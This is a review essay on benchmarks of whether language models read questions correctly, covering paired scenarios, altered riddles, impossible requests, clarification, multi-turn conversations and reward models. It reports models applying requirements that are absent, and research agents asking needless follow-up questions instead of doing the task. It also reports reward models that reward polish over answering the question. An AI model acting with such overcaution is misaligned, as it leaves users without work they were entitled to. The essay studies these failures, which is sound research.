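CORE-100 meets that standard. Each of its 100 scenarios has an active and a removed version that differ by one small edit. In one, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which makes the object light enough to carry. Claude drafted the texts, but human raters decided the right answers. Five raters judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the choice and the edit reversed it. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that nothing else had changed. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two options.

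| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank by p_A | Rank by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 6 | 6 |
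| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | | |

All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one, so one-sided accuracy overstates every model's performance, by 0.04 to 0.11. Counting both kinds of error also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and only slightly. The human figures are somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and discarded the scenarios on which people disagreed.

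The errors are systematic. When each model was scored on its most frequent answer, Claude Opus 4.6 got both versions right in 81 scenarios and chose the cautious option both times in the other 19. Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious option both times in 39 scenarios and the tempting option both times in 19.

Selectivity weights the two kinds of error equally, although one often matters more to the user. Somebody who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets it, but somebody who walks to the car wash cannot wash the car. Selectivity may therefore understate how useful a model with high over-activation is for everyday advice. But the errors count equally as evidence about comprehension, because in both cases the model gave the same answer to two questions with different right answers.

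Comprehension also requires that answers stay the same when a change to the question does not matter. CORE-100 tests this with a third version of each scenario, which adds an irrelevant clause to the active version, such as that the couch has a light grey cover. This changed accuracy by at most 0.023. A fourth version states the requirement outright, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry. Accuracy then rose from 0.80 to 0.97 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.87 to 0.98 for GPT-OSS-120B. These models could evidently use the requirement once it was stated, which fits the view that they often fail to apply knowledge they have.

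Question pairs can also mislead an automatic judge if both versions share one set of grading notes, because notes about the requirement are false for the removed version. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100. Given only the question, the right choice and the answer, it graded all 480 correctly. Given shared notes that described the requirement, it still graded the 360 answers to the other versions correctly, but it marked 95 of 96 right answers to the removed version as wrong. An evaluation that used such notes would report far more over-activation than the models showed.

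### Riddles without the trick

The car wash question became famous because models got it wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) started instead with riddles that models tend to get right. They collected 30 from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, the question is how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that the horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which fits a one-night stay without any trick.

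Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. An automatic judge graded the answers and accepted alternatives that made sense. Its grades agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. In a separate experiment, 100 people at Princeton University each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
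| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Averaged over both kinds of riddle, the models scored about 68% and the people about 66%, but they made opposite mistakes. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. People used a far-fetched interpretation on only 11.6% of the altered riddles, and more often missed the trick where there was one.

Fascendini and colleagues then tested whether the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of an original and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, reproducing 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Across the nine models, those that reproduced more riddles tended to answer more originals correctly. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the less likely it was to answer the altered version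 correctly. This is what one would expect if models sometimes answer a famous question instead of the one asked.

However, a model can memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles, but Claude answered about 30% of the altered versions correctly, while Gemini answered 91% correctly.

None of the nine models ran with extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. The results therefore do not show how well the models do when they can check a first idea before answering.

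The comparison with people also has a weakness. Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but they kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. Most of the people therefore had no famous answer in mind to mislead them. A fairer comparison would use people who knew the originals well. The Moses illusion suggests they would make some of the same mistakes, although this study doesn't show how many.

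A few of the altered riddles are odd questions. In one, a girl is holding an open book and reading it, and the question is how she is using it. A reader might reasonably suspect a trick, because people rarely ask questions they have just answered. Some of the models' far-fetched answers may therefore reflect a sensible guess about why anyone would ask. This explanation is less plausible for Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the original riddles but looked for a trick in about 78% of the altered ones.

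### Requests that nobody could carry out

In the tests described so far, one of the available options works. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines requests in which nothing the user proposes can work. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 prompts in Chinese that ask for a plan or a calculation. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and the user asks how many trips this takes and what it costs. Others propose studying tomorrow to improve yesterday's exam result, or paying a supermarket in amusement park tokens. A model succeeds if it points out the problem and doesn't produce the plan.

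Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 followed with 45.5%, eight models were below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Success rates were lower on prompts that contained more numbers. This fits the idea that numbers lead a model to calculate, although prompts with many numbers may also be harder in other ways.

Wu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these rates do not describe everyday use. They tried candidate prompts on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, kept those that produced failures, and rewrote natural-sounding ones that a model had handled too easily. All four models are also among the 12 in the results, and the selection may have lowered their scores more than those of the other eight.

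Many responses mentioned the problem and then produced the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of cases after recognising the problem, and Kimi K2 in 81.8%. But these percentages leave out every response in which the model recognised the problem and declined. When those responses are included, the rate calculated from the published figures is about 56% for GLM-5.1, which is still a substantial failure, and about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

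Complying after a warning doesn't always miss the question either. Suppose a model tells the user that a funnel can't hold sand, then adds that a bucket with the same 8-kilogram limit would take 38 trips. The user learns that the plan is impossible and gets a useful number. SaliTrap could count this as a failure, although the warning corrects the user and arguably settles what they needed to know. A response that mentions the problem in passing and then schedules the workers with their funnel is much worse, but the scoring doesn't separate the two cases.

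To test whether models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues took the requests where four models had noticed a problem early but complied. They repeated those requests to the models with added instructions, and also asked about the impossible claim by itself, for instance whether an open funnel can hold sand. When asked only about the claim, the models recognised the impossibility in 90% to 97% of cases. An instruction that announced a trap gave similar results. A gentler hint that the task might be impossible worked in 93% to 99% of cases for Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, but in only 60% for Claude Opus 4.6.

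Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. This is likely for the cases they tested, but in all of those the model had already mentioned the problem, so we would expect it to recognise the problem again. They did not repeat the experiment on responses that never mentioned a problem, where missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation. They also did not ask about similar claims that are true, which would have shown whether the models tended to answer "impossible" to questions of this kind regardless of the facts.

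### Whether better instructions help

If models often have the relevant knowledge, an added instruction might get them to use it. Several experiments report large improvements from adding one, but the improvements are much smaller in those that also test a slightly changed version of the question.

Jo tried different instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs each. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving to the car wash. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Facts about the user, including where the car was parked, raised the share of runs that recommended driving to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result raised it to 85%. In all 17 successful runs the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote about getting the person there. According to Jo, once the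 model has written down the right goal, its later words follow from it.

The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instruction with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave the right answer in 100 out of 100 runs. When the instruction was placed inside the much longer instructions of a commercial interview coaching product, the rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The product's instructions told the model to lead with specifics. In one run, the model recommended walking before it correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

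Wu and colleagues also found large gains on SaliTrap. Their most effective instruction was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic prerequisites. With it, the success rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But every SaliTrap request is impossible, so a model that rejected all requests would score 100%. Jo's experiments have the same problem, because they include no question where walking is the right answer.

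Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to test three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold, and to break the goal into steps or resources. After correction for multiple tests, only one of the 12 combinations showed a statistically significant improvement in selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by just 0.04.

| Model and instruction | Right when the problem is present | Right when it is absent |
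|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, set out the task (Jo) | 0% → 85% | not tested |
| GLM-5.1, check prerequisites (Wu and colleagues) | 26% → 57% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, list conditions (Li and colleagues) | 92% → 92% | 69% → 65% |
| DeepSeek R1, break down the goal (Li and colleagues) | 96% → 100% | 88% → 89% |

Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse overall. It made no real difference when a requirement applied, but it led the model to apply more requirements that were absent. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing, did much more harm, lowering DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Accuracy on the active versions barely changed, so a test using only those versions would have missed the damage.

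A combined score can also hide the effect of an instruction. On HOB, an instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on prompts with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall improvement came from prompts where the requirement had been removed.

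The studies do not directly contradict each other. Most of the models in CORE-100 did well on the active versions and so had little room to improve, while those in SaliTrap started from very low rates. The models, instructions and answer formats also differed. SaliTrap and Jo's experiments show that an instruction can make a model point out a problem more often, but only a paired test can show whether it also makes the model report problems that are not there. SaliTrap would need a second version of each request that can be carried out, for example with a bucket in place of the funnel.

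### What newer models have solved

Some models have largely solved the kind of problem that made the car wash question famous. On the 16 scenarios in CORE-100 where something had to be present at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right in 96% of trials. GPT-5.4 was right in only 47% and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, so Li and colleagues' statement that frontier models have not solved the problem is true of only some of them. In a later, undated poll on Opper's website, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking.

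Fewer models respond correctly when a requirement does not apply. In CORE-100, even the best models acted on an absent requirement in 12% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6, which made no errors when the requirement was active, did so in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of the altered riddles correctly, so a model can do well when the familiar answer is wrong, but the next best of the nine models, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered only about 62% correctly.

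None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The original car wash question would now be a poor test of them, because their training text may include the many discussions of it and its answer. Asking them about the gift card as well would show whether they had only learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up.

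## Tests with incomplete or ambiguous requests

The car wash question leaves out a requirement that a careful reader can work out, but many requests leave out something that only the user knows. If somebody asks whether drug A lowers mortality compared with drug B and doesn't mention that the patient is 80, the model can't infer the patient's age from the question. It can guess what the user meant, cover several readings in one answer, or ask.

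### When to guess and when to ask

Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right, L the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of reading and answering one clarifying question. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking is cheaper than guessing when

c < (1 − p)L.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user means adults in general and a 20% chance that they mean people over 65. The figures below are invented and show how many minutes the user would lose.

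| | Guess | Cover both readings | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence answer, where a wrong guess costs 2 minutes | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Long report, where a wrong guess costs 30 minutes | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 10 | 0.5 |

For the short answer, covering both readings is best because it takes only one more sentence. If the guess were 95% likely to be right, guessing would be better still, wasting 0.1 minutes on average. For the long report, asking takes far less time than guessing or covering both readings. The case for asking is stronger if the user might not notice a wrong guess and might treat the patient based on it.

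These estimates assume that the user replies. If the chance of no reply is n, and the user loses 60 minutes by going without a report, the expected loss from asking is about 0.5 + 60n minutes. That exceeds the 6 minutes for guessing when n is above roughly 9%. An agent that works overnight, when a reply is unlikely, should usually state its assumption and finish the report.

### Whether models notice and ask

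Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

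Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect the ambiguity but don't show it. Models detect it less reliably than this suggests, because most of them called many clear questions ambiguous. A wrong guess about a film's cast is also easy to correct, so answering straight away was often reasonable. More worryingly, models asked for clarification even less often when given Wikipedia passages, although no passage can reveal which film the user meant. Search-augmented models normally receive such passages.

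A model that asks for clarification must also ask the right question. *QuestBench* (2025) gave models problems with a missing fact and scored whether they picked the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview picked correctly on 98% and 91% of problems in two mathematics sets, but on only 50% in logic and 42% in planning. A badly chosen question wastes the user's time and doesn't reduce the risk of a wrong guess.

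Users may also have preferences they don't think to mention. *UserBench* (2025) simulates such users, and many models, including GPT-4o, guessed early instead of drawing out the users' preferences.

But an agent can ask questions often without judging well when they are needed. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to clarify requests. Its agent asked a question about 85.6% of vague instructions, and when the test also included complete instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. An agent that questioned every instruction would get a perfect score on the first measure, just as a model that always says "drive" would pass a car wash test in which "drive" is always the right answer.

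### One request in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the missing details arrive later. They split complete instructions into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. A conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so a model could guess wrongly at first and still succeed.

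The experiment used 600 instructions, six kinds of task and 15 models, and produced more than 200,000 conversations. As a control, the researchers sent all the pieces of each instruction in one message. GPT-4.1's results on four of the tasks are typical.

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
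| Write a database query | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Call software tools | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Solve a maths problem | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

Revealing an instruction one piece at a time lowered scores by an average of 39% across all models and tasks, compared with giving the complete instruction at once. Sending all the reworded pieces together lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a test of only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to make results unreliable. Neither model's scores fell on a translation task in which each message added two sentences to translate. The difficulty seems to arise when a later detail changes the answer to what came before.

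Models became somewhat less capable and much less consistent. Their scores in the best runs fell by 16% on average, and the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the request came in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3, so progress on this measure has been modest. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) reports much larger losses on four of the tasks. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7% to 60.8%. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the second paper left out the two tasks on which models score low even with complete instructions.

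Access to documents doesn't remove the loss either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the loss with every retrieval method it tested, and the method that did best on complete questions lost the most points.

### Why an early guess might persist

Laban and colleagues propose that a model fills the gaps in an early message with assumptions, answers the question it has assumed, and keeps building on that answer even when new details contradict it. In maths and coding conversations, models averaged 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. But this comparison is weak evidence, because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a correct first attempt always falls in the last fifth of the turns.

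The answers themselves provide better evidence. Correct programs written from requests given in pieces were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, as expected if they still contained remnants of earlier guesses. When the researchers restated every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. It scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces at the start of a new conversation, so something in the earlier exchange was still lowering its score.

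Li, Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own replies caused the drop in scores when requests were split. They took finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had it write the last answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0% to 57.7%, whereas splitting the requests had lowered scores by about 19 points on average. The small average gain combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Tool-calling scores rose by 22 points, while code scores fell by 13, perhaps because early drafts of a program contain useful work as well as bad assumptions.

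Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway. Li, Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with one small model, Qwen3-14B, and found that removing its replies helped far more than rerunning the last answer. Early commitment therefore does cause failure in many conversations, but it probably doesn't fully explain the average loss.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that guessing early is sensible for a model trained to be helpful. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between what users say and how models interpret it. In these experiments the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so a model may take the next message as approval. A real user might well object. That could make a large difference, because models struggle to correct themselves unaided but often can when told where the error is, according to research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026).

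To test their explanation, Liu, Zhu and colleagues had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, and gave the answering model only that request. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. They also argue that better training alone cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. This is true of the first few messages, but by the end the user has supplied every detail, or the rewriting could not have worked. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, which contradicts their argument.

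### Research agents with vague questions

A deep research agent usually has only one message to work from. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and then revised because the first answer was unsatisfactory. The first versions most often lacked a precise technical term or a limit on scope, such as a period or population. Wen and colleagues then removed similar details from benchmark questions and graded the agents' reports against rubrics for the original questions. On one set of questions, ResearchQA, the agents scored as follows:

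| Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Technical terms made generic | All important details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.9% | 21.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 33.4% |

On two other sets of questions, 70.9% of the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims when the questions were complete, and 68.8% did when they were vaguest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking the links would therefore not have warned a reader that an answer missed the intended question. One of the original questions was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report dealt mainly with bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%.

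The lower scores are partly due to the missing details, which no agent could have recovered once the researchers had deleted them. The agents' failure to ask for clarification is more revealing. Even on the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked in only 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer. In most of the remaining runs, the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their search queries also used fewer words from the user's question and more words that appeared in neither the question nor the pages they had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents were filling the gaps with what they had learned in training, which resembles the early guesses in Laban and colleagues' conversations.

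Reports that stated an assumption often lost more points than those that did not. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the question was hardest to interpret, so the lower scores don't mean that stating them is harmful. The rubric also gives no credit for letting the user see and correct the assumption.

Agents that carry out tasks can fail even less visibly. In *AM-Bench* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues took 48 computer tasks and made their goals, background information or constraints ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73. The test is severe, since an agent that never learns of a rule can obey it only by luck or caution. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the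 unfinished work but would prevent few of the violations.

### Asking when nobody can reply

The opposite failure appeared in *LIFESEARCH*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), a test of 12 research agents on 203 everyday and professional tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of doing the research. The test system did not reply, so a run could end without a report to grade. Experts had already rewritten the tasks to be self-contained, so the questions were less likely to be necessary.

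Wang and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but it can't have ruined GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which was still the highest of the 12. The behaviour isn't always a fault, either. In a chat, the same question could save a user half an hour, but in a benchmark without replies, a necessary question lowers the score as much as a pointless one. Wen and colleagues' test and AM-Bench also leave questions unanswered, so a low score on either can include cases where the agent was right to ask. A fair test would have to tell the agent whether anyone is available to answer and include both complete and incomplete requests.

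### Whose intention the tests measure

In most of these experiments, the researchers write a complete request, remove parts of it, and treat the original as what the user meant. But the incomplete request can also be a broader question. Somebody who asks about "pain relievers" may want to know about all of them, and a report on all of them would then answer the question but still lose points under a rubric written for one class. Ordinary benchmarks have a related problem. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) found that models scored better when researchers reworded underspecified questions to fit the expected answers.

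It is also unclear how well simulated users represent real ones. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations and found that simulation errors affected only about 2% of them, so these errors do not explain the large losses. But their simulated user always states the overall goal first, eventually provides every detail and never gives up. They believe that real conversations go worse. Some might go better, given Liu, Zhu and colleagues' point about users who never object. Neither study measured this with real users.

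Wen and colleagues' logs come closer to ordinary use, because the people who asked the questions also decided whether the answers were good enough. In 176 of the 203 cases where they revised a question, the final version contained information missing from the first. These cases come from three people who used one system for two weeks. The researchers had asked them to keep revising until they were satisfied, whereas other users might have accepted the first well-written report.

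## Experiments on whether automatic graders read the question

If a reward model or automatic judge scores polish and ignores the question, training will favour answers that miss the question, and leaderboards will not reveal the problem. In 2024 researchers showed that a fixed reply unrelated to the question could score well on automatic leaderboards. Later experiments delete the question, swap it for another or change it slightly to measure how much a grader's score depends on it.

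### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual way to fit a reward model to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and predicts each choice from the gap between the two answers' scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out how the training works. For each pair of answers in the data, the model incurs a loss of

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

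which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all pairs.

Suppose the score is the sum of three parts. One depends only on the prompt, one only on the response (its polish and length, for instance), and one on how well the response answers the prompt. The table shows what can go wrong, using invented figures for two of the answers to the drug question.

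| | Prompt only | Response only | Match between them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism answer (polished, misses the question) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Clumsy answer (badly written, answers it) | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The mechanism answer leads by 2.5 points in polish and trails by 1.5 in responsiveness. Its overall lead is therefore 1 point, and the model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer it. If the response-only part counted half as much, the clumsy answer would score 0.25 points higher. The prompt-only part makes no difference because it adds the same amount to both scores.

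The part of a score that depends only on the prompt cancels out only when the answers being compared share a prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied what happens when developers pool answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring 30% as training data. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score didn't change how answers to the same prompt ranked against each other, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

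The match part can also cancel, which is a more serious problem for responsiveness. If both answers in a training pair address the question equally well, the pair can teach the model only about their other differences. A reward model trained mostly on such pairs gets little training signal for recognizing answers that miss the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, similarly criticize ordinary Bradley-Terry training because it can widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses without using the prompt. Length is an easy difference to learn. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which also contain more words.

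### Deleting the question

The most direct test is to hide the question from the grader. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with four open reward models that score solutions to maths problems. These models are trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, and each score estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

Xu and colleagues measured how far each change to the input moved the score, in either direction. Deleting the question generally moved the score less than deleting half of the solution's steps or deleting all the steps except the final answer. Replacing the question with one from a different problem moved the score more than deleting the question did. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones moved the score most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

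Deleting the question also had little effect on how the reward models ranked several solutions to the same problem. Xu and colleagues measured the practical effect using best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with N = 8, averaged over four sets of maths problems. A small Llama model wrote the solutions for the first two rows, and a stronger Qwen model wrote the rest.

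| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | Question deleted | Question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, trained on each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Selecting answers with the reward models still produced about 60% to 90% of the usual improvement when the models were not given the question. When they were given the wrong question, selecting with three of the four models produced no improvement.

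Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem is overstated. The results in the second and third columns support the claim about coherence, but those in the last column count against the claim about understanding, because a reward model that ignored the question would choose the same solutions whichever question it received.

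A simpler explanation for why deleting the question does so little harm is that a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and states what is being solved for, so a reward model can infer much of the question from it. All eight candidates were also attempts at the same problem, so few would have been sound solutions to a different one, which is the case where a grader would most need to see the question.

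Changing the numbers in the question is a closer test of whether graders catch missed questions, because the old solution then answers a different question. The large effect suggests that the reward models compared the numbers in the question with those in the solution. But Xu and colleagues report only the size of the change in score, so their figures don't show how often the score fell, as it should have.

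The experiment covers only mathematics and only reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It is much harder to infer the user's question from a general overview of two drugs than from a worked math solution. When grading such an overview, a grader might depend more on seeing the question or might miss more failures, and we can't tell which from these results.

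### Pairing a response with the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a swap test on ordinary requests, scoring each of 1,038 responses with its own prompt and with various others. The responses came from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness. The main results are for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The fall in score is measured in standard deviations of each model's scores for the original pairs. A fall of 1 is therefore about as large as the ordinary variation between responses, and the number of points it represents can differ between models. Comparisons between models need care, since a model whose ordinary scores vary widely will show a smaller fall for the same loss of points.

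| Substitute prompt | Average fall in score, range over six models | Responses that scored highest with their own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.09 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| Most similar wording in the dataset | 1.19 to 3.38 | 90% to 98% |
| Related, but asks for something else | 1.08 to 2.55 | 94% to 97% |
| Broader version of the question | 0.67 to 1.19 | 90% to 95% |
| Narrower version of the question | 0.70 to 1.29 | 69% to 79% |

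The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first two rows compare the original prompt with four others and the third row compares it with three. But the drops with random prompts are large, so all six models clearly use the prompt. General language models prompted to act as judges also used it. On an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, three of them lowered their scores by 2.06 to 2.92 standard deviations when the original prompt was replaced with a random one.

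Pairing a response with a random prompt is an easy test because a grader can detect the mismatch from the topic alone, as when the response is a recipe and the prompt asks about tax. Answers that miss the question usually stay on topic. For example, an answer that compares drug A with a placebo makes the wrong comparison for a question about drug A and drug B, but it shares most of the question's vocabulary. Choosing the most similar prompt in the dataset didn't make the test much harder, probably because the closest of about 500 prompts still tends to ask about something else.

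The prompts written specially for the test are more informative. With the narrower question, a small fall in score may be right, because a response that answers a whole question usually answers part of it too. With the broader question, the response covers only part of what the prompt asks for and should lose marks. Its score nearly always fell, but for most of the models it fell less than a third as far as it did with a random prompt. Some credit for a partial answer is reasonable, but a fall of about one standard deviation is small enough that ordinary differences in style could offset it.

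The six models differed greatly in how much they relied on the response alone. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by 0.47 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in people's ratings, but by only 0.02 when random prompts replaced the original. For Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure fell only from 0.40 to 0.31. About three-quarters of the relationship between Tulu's scores and people's ratings therefore remained without the right question.

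A grader's sensitivity to the prompt can also depend on whether the input includes the marker that closes the text. With random prompts, scores from URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell by 3.25 standard deviations with the marker and 0.28 without it. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the fall shrank from 3.16 to 0.51. A developer who makes a small formatting mistake could therefore end up with a grader that barely responds to the question.

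### Answers to a neighbouring question

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, includes a test called Focus. A language model slightly rewrites a real user's prompt so that good answers to the new version fail to answer the original. The grader receives the original prompt with four answers, one written for that prompt and three written for altered versions. It passes if it gives the highest score to the answer written for the original prompt. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

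Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model on the benchmark overall, passed on 98.4% of the 495 prompts. Large general models did worse as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 92.1%, Claude Opus 4 on 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80.5%, although Gemini was easily the best of these three at grading mathematics. A model that is good at solving problems can evidently still fail to detect that an answer addresses a slightly different problem.

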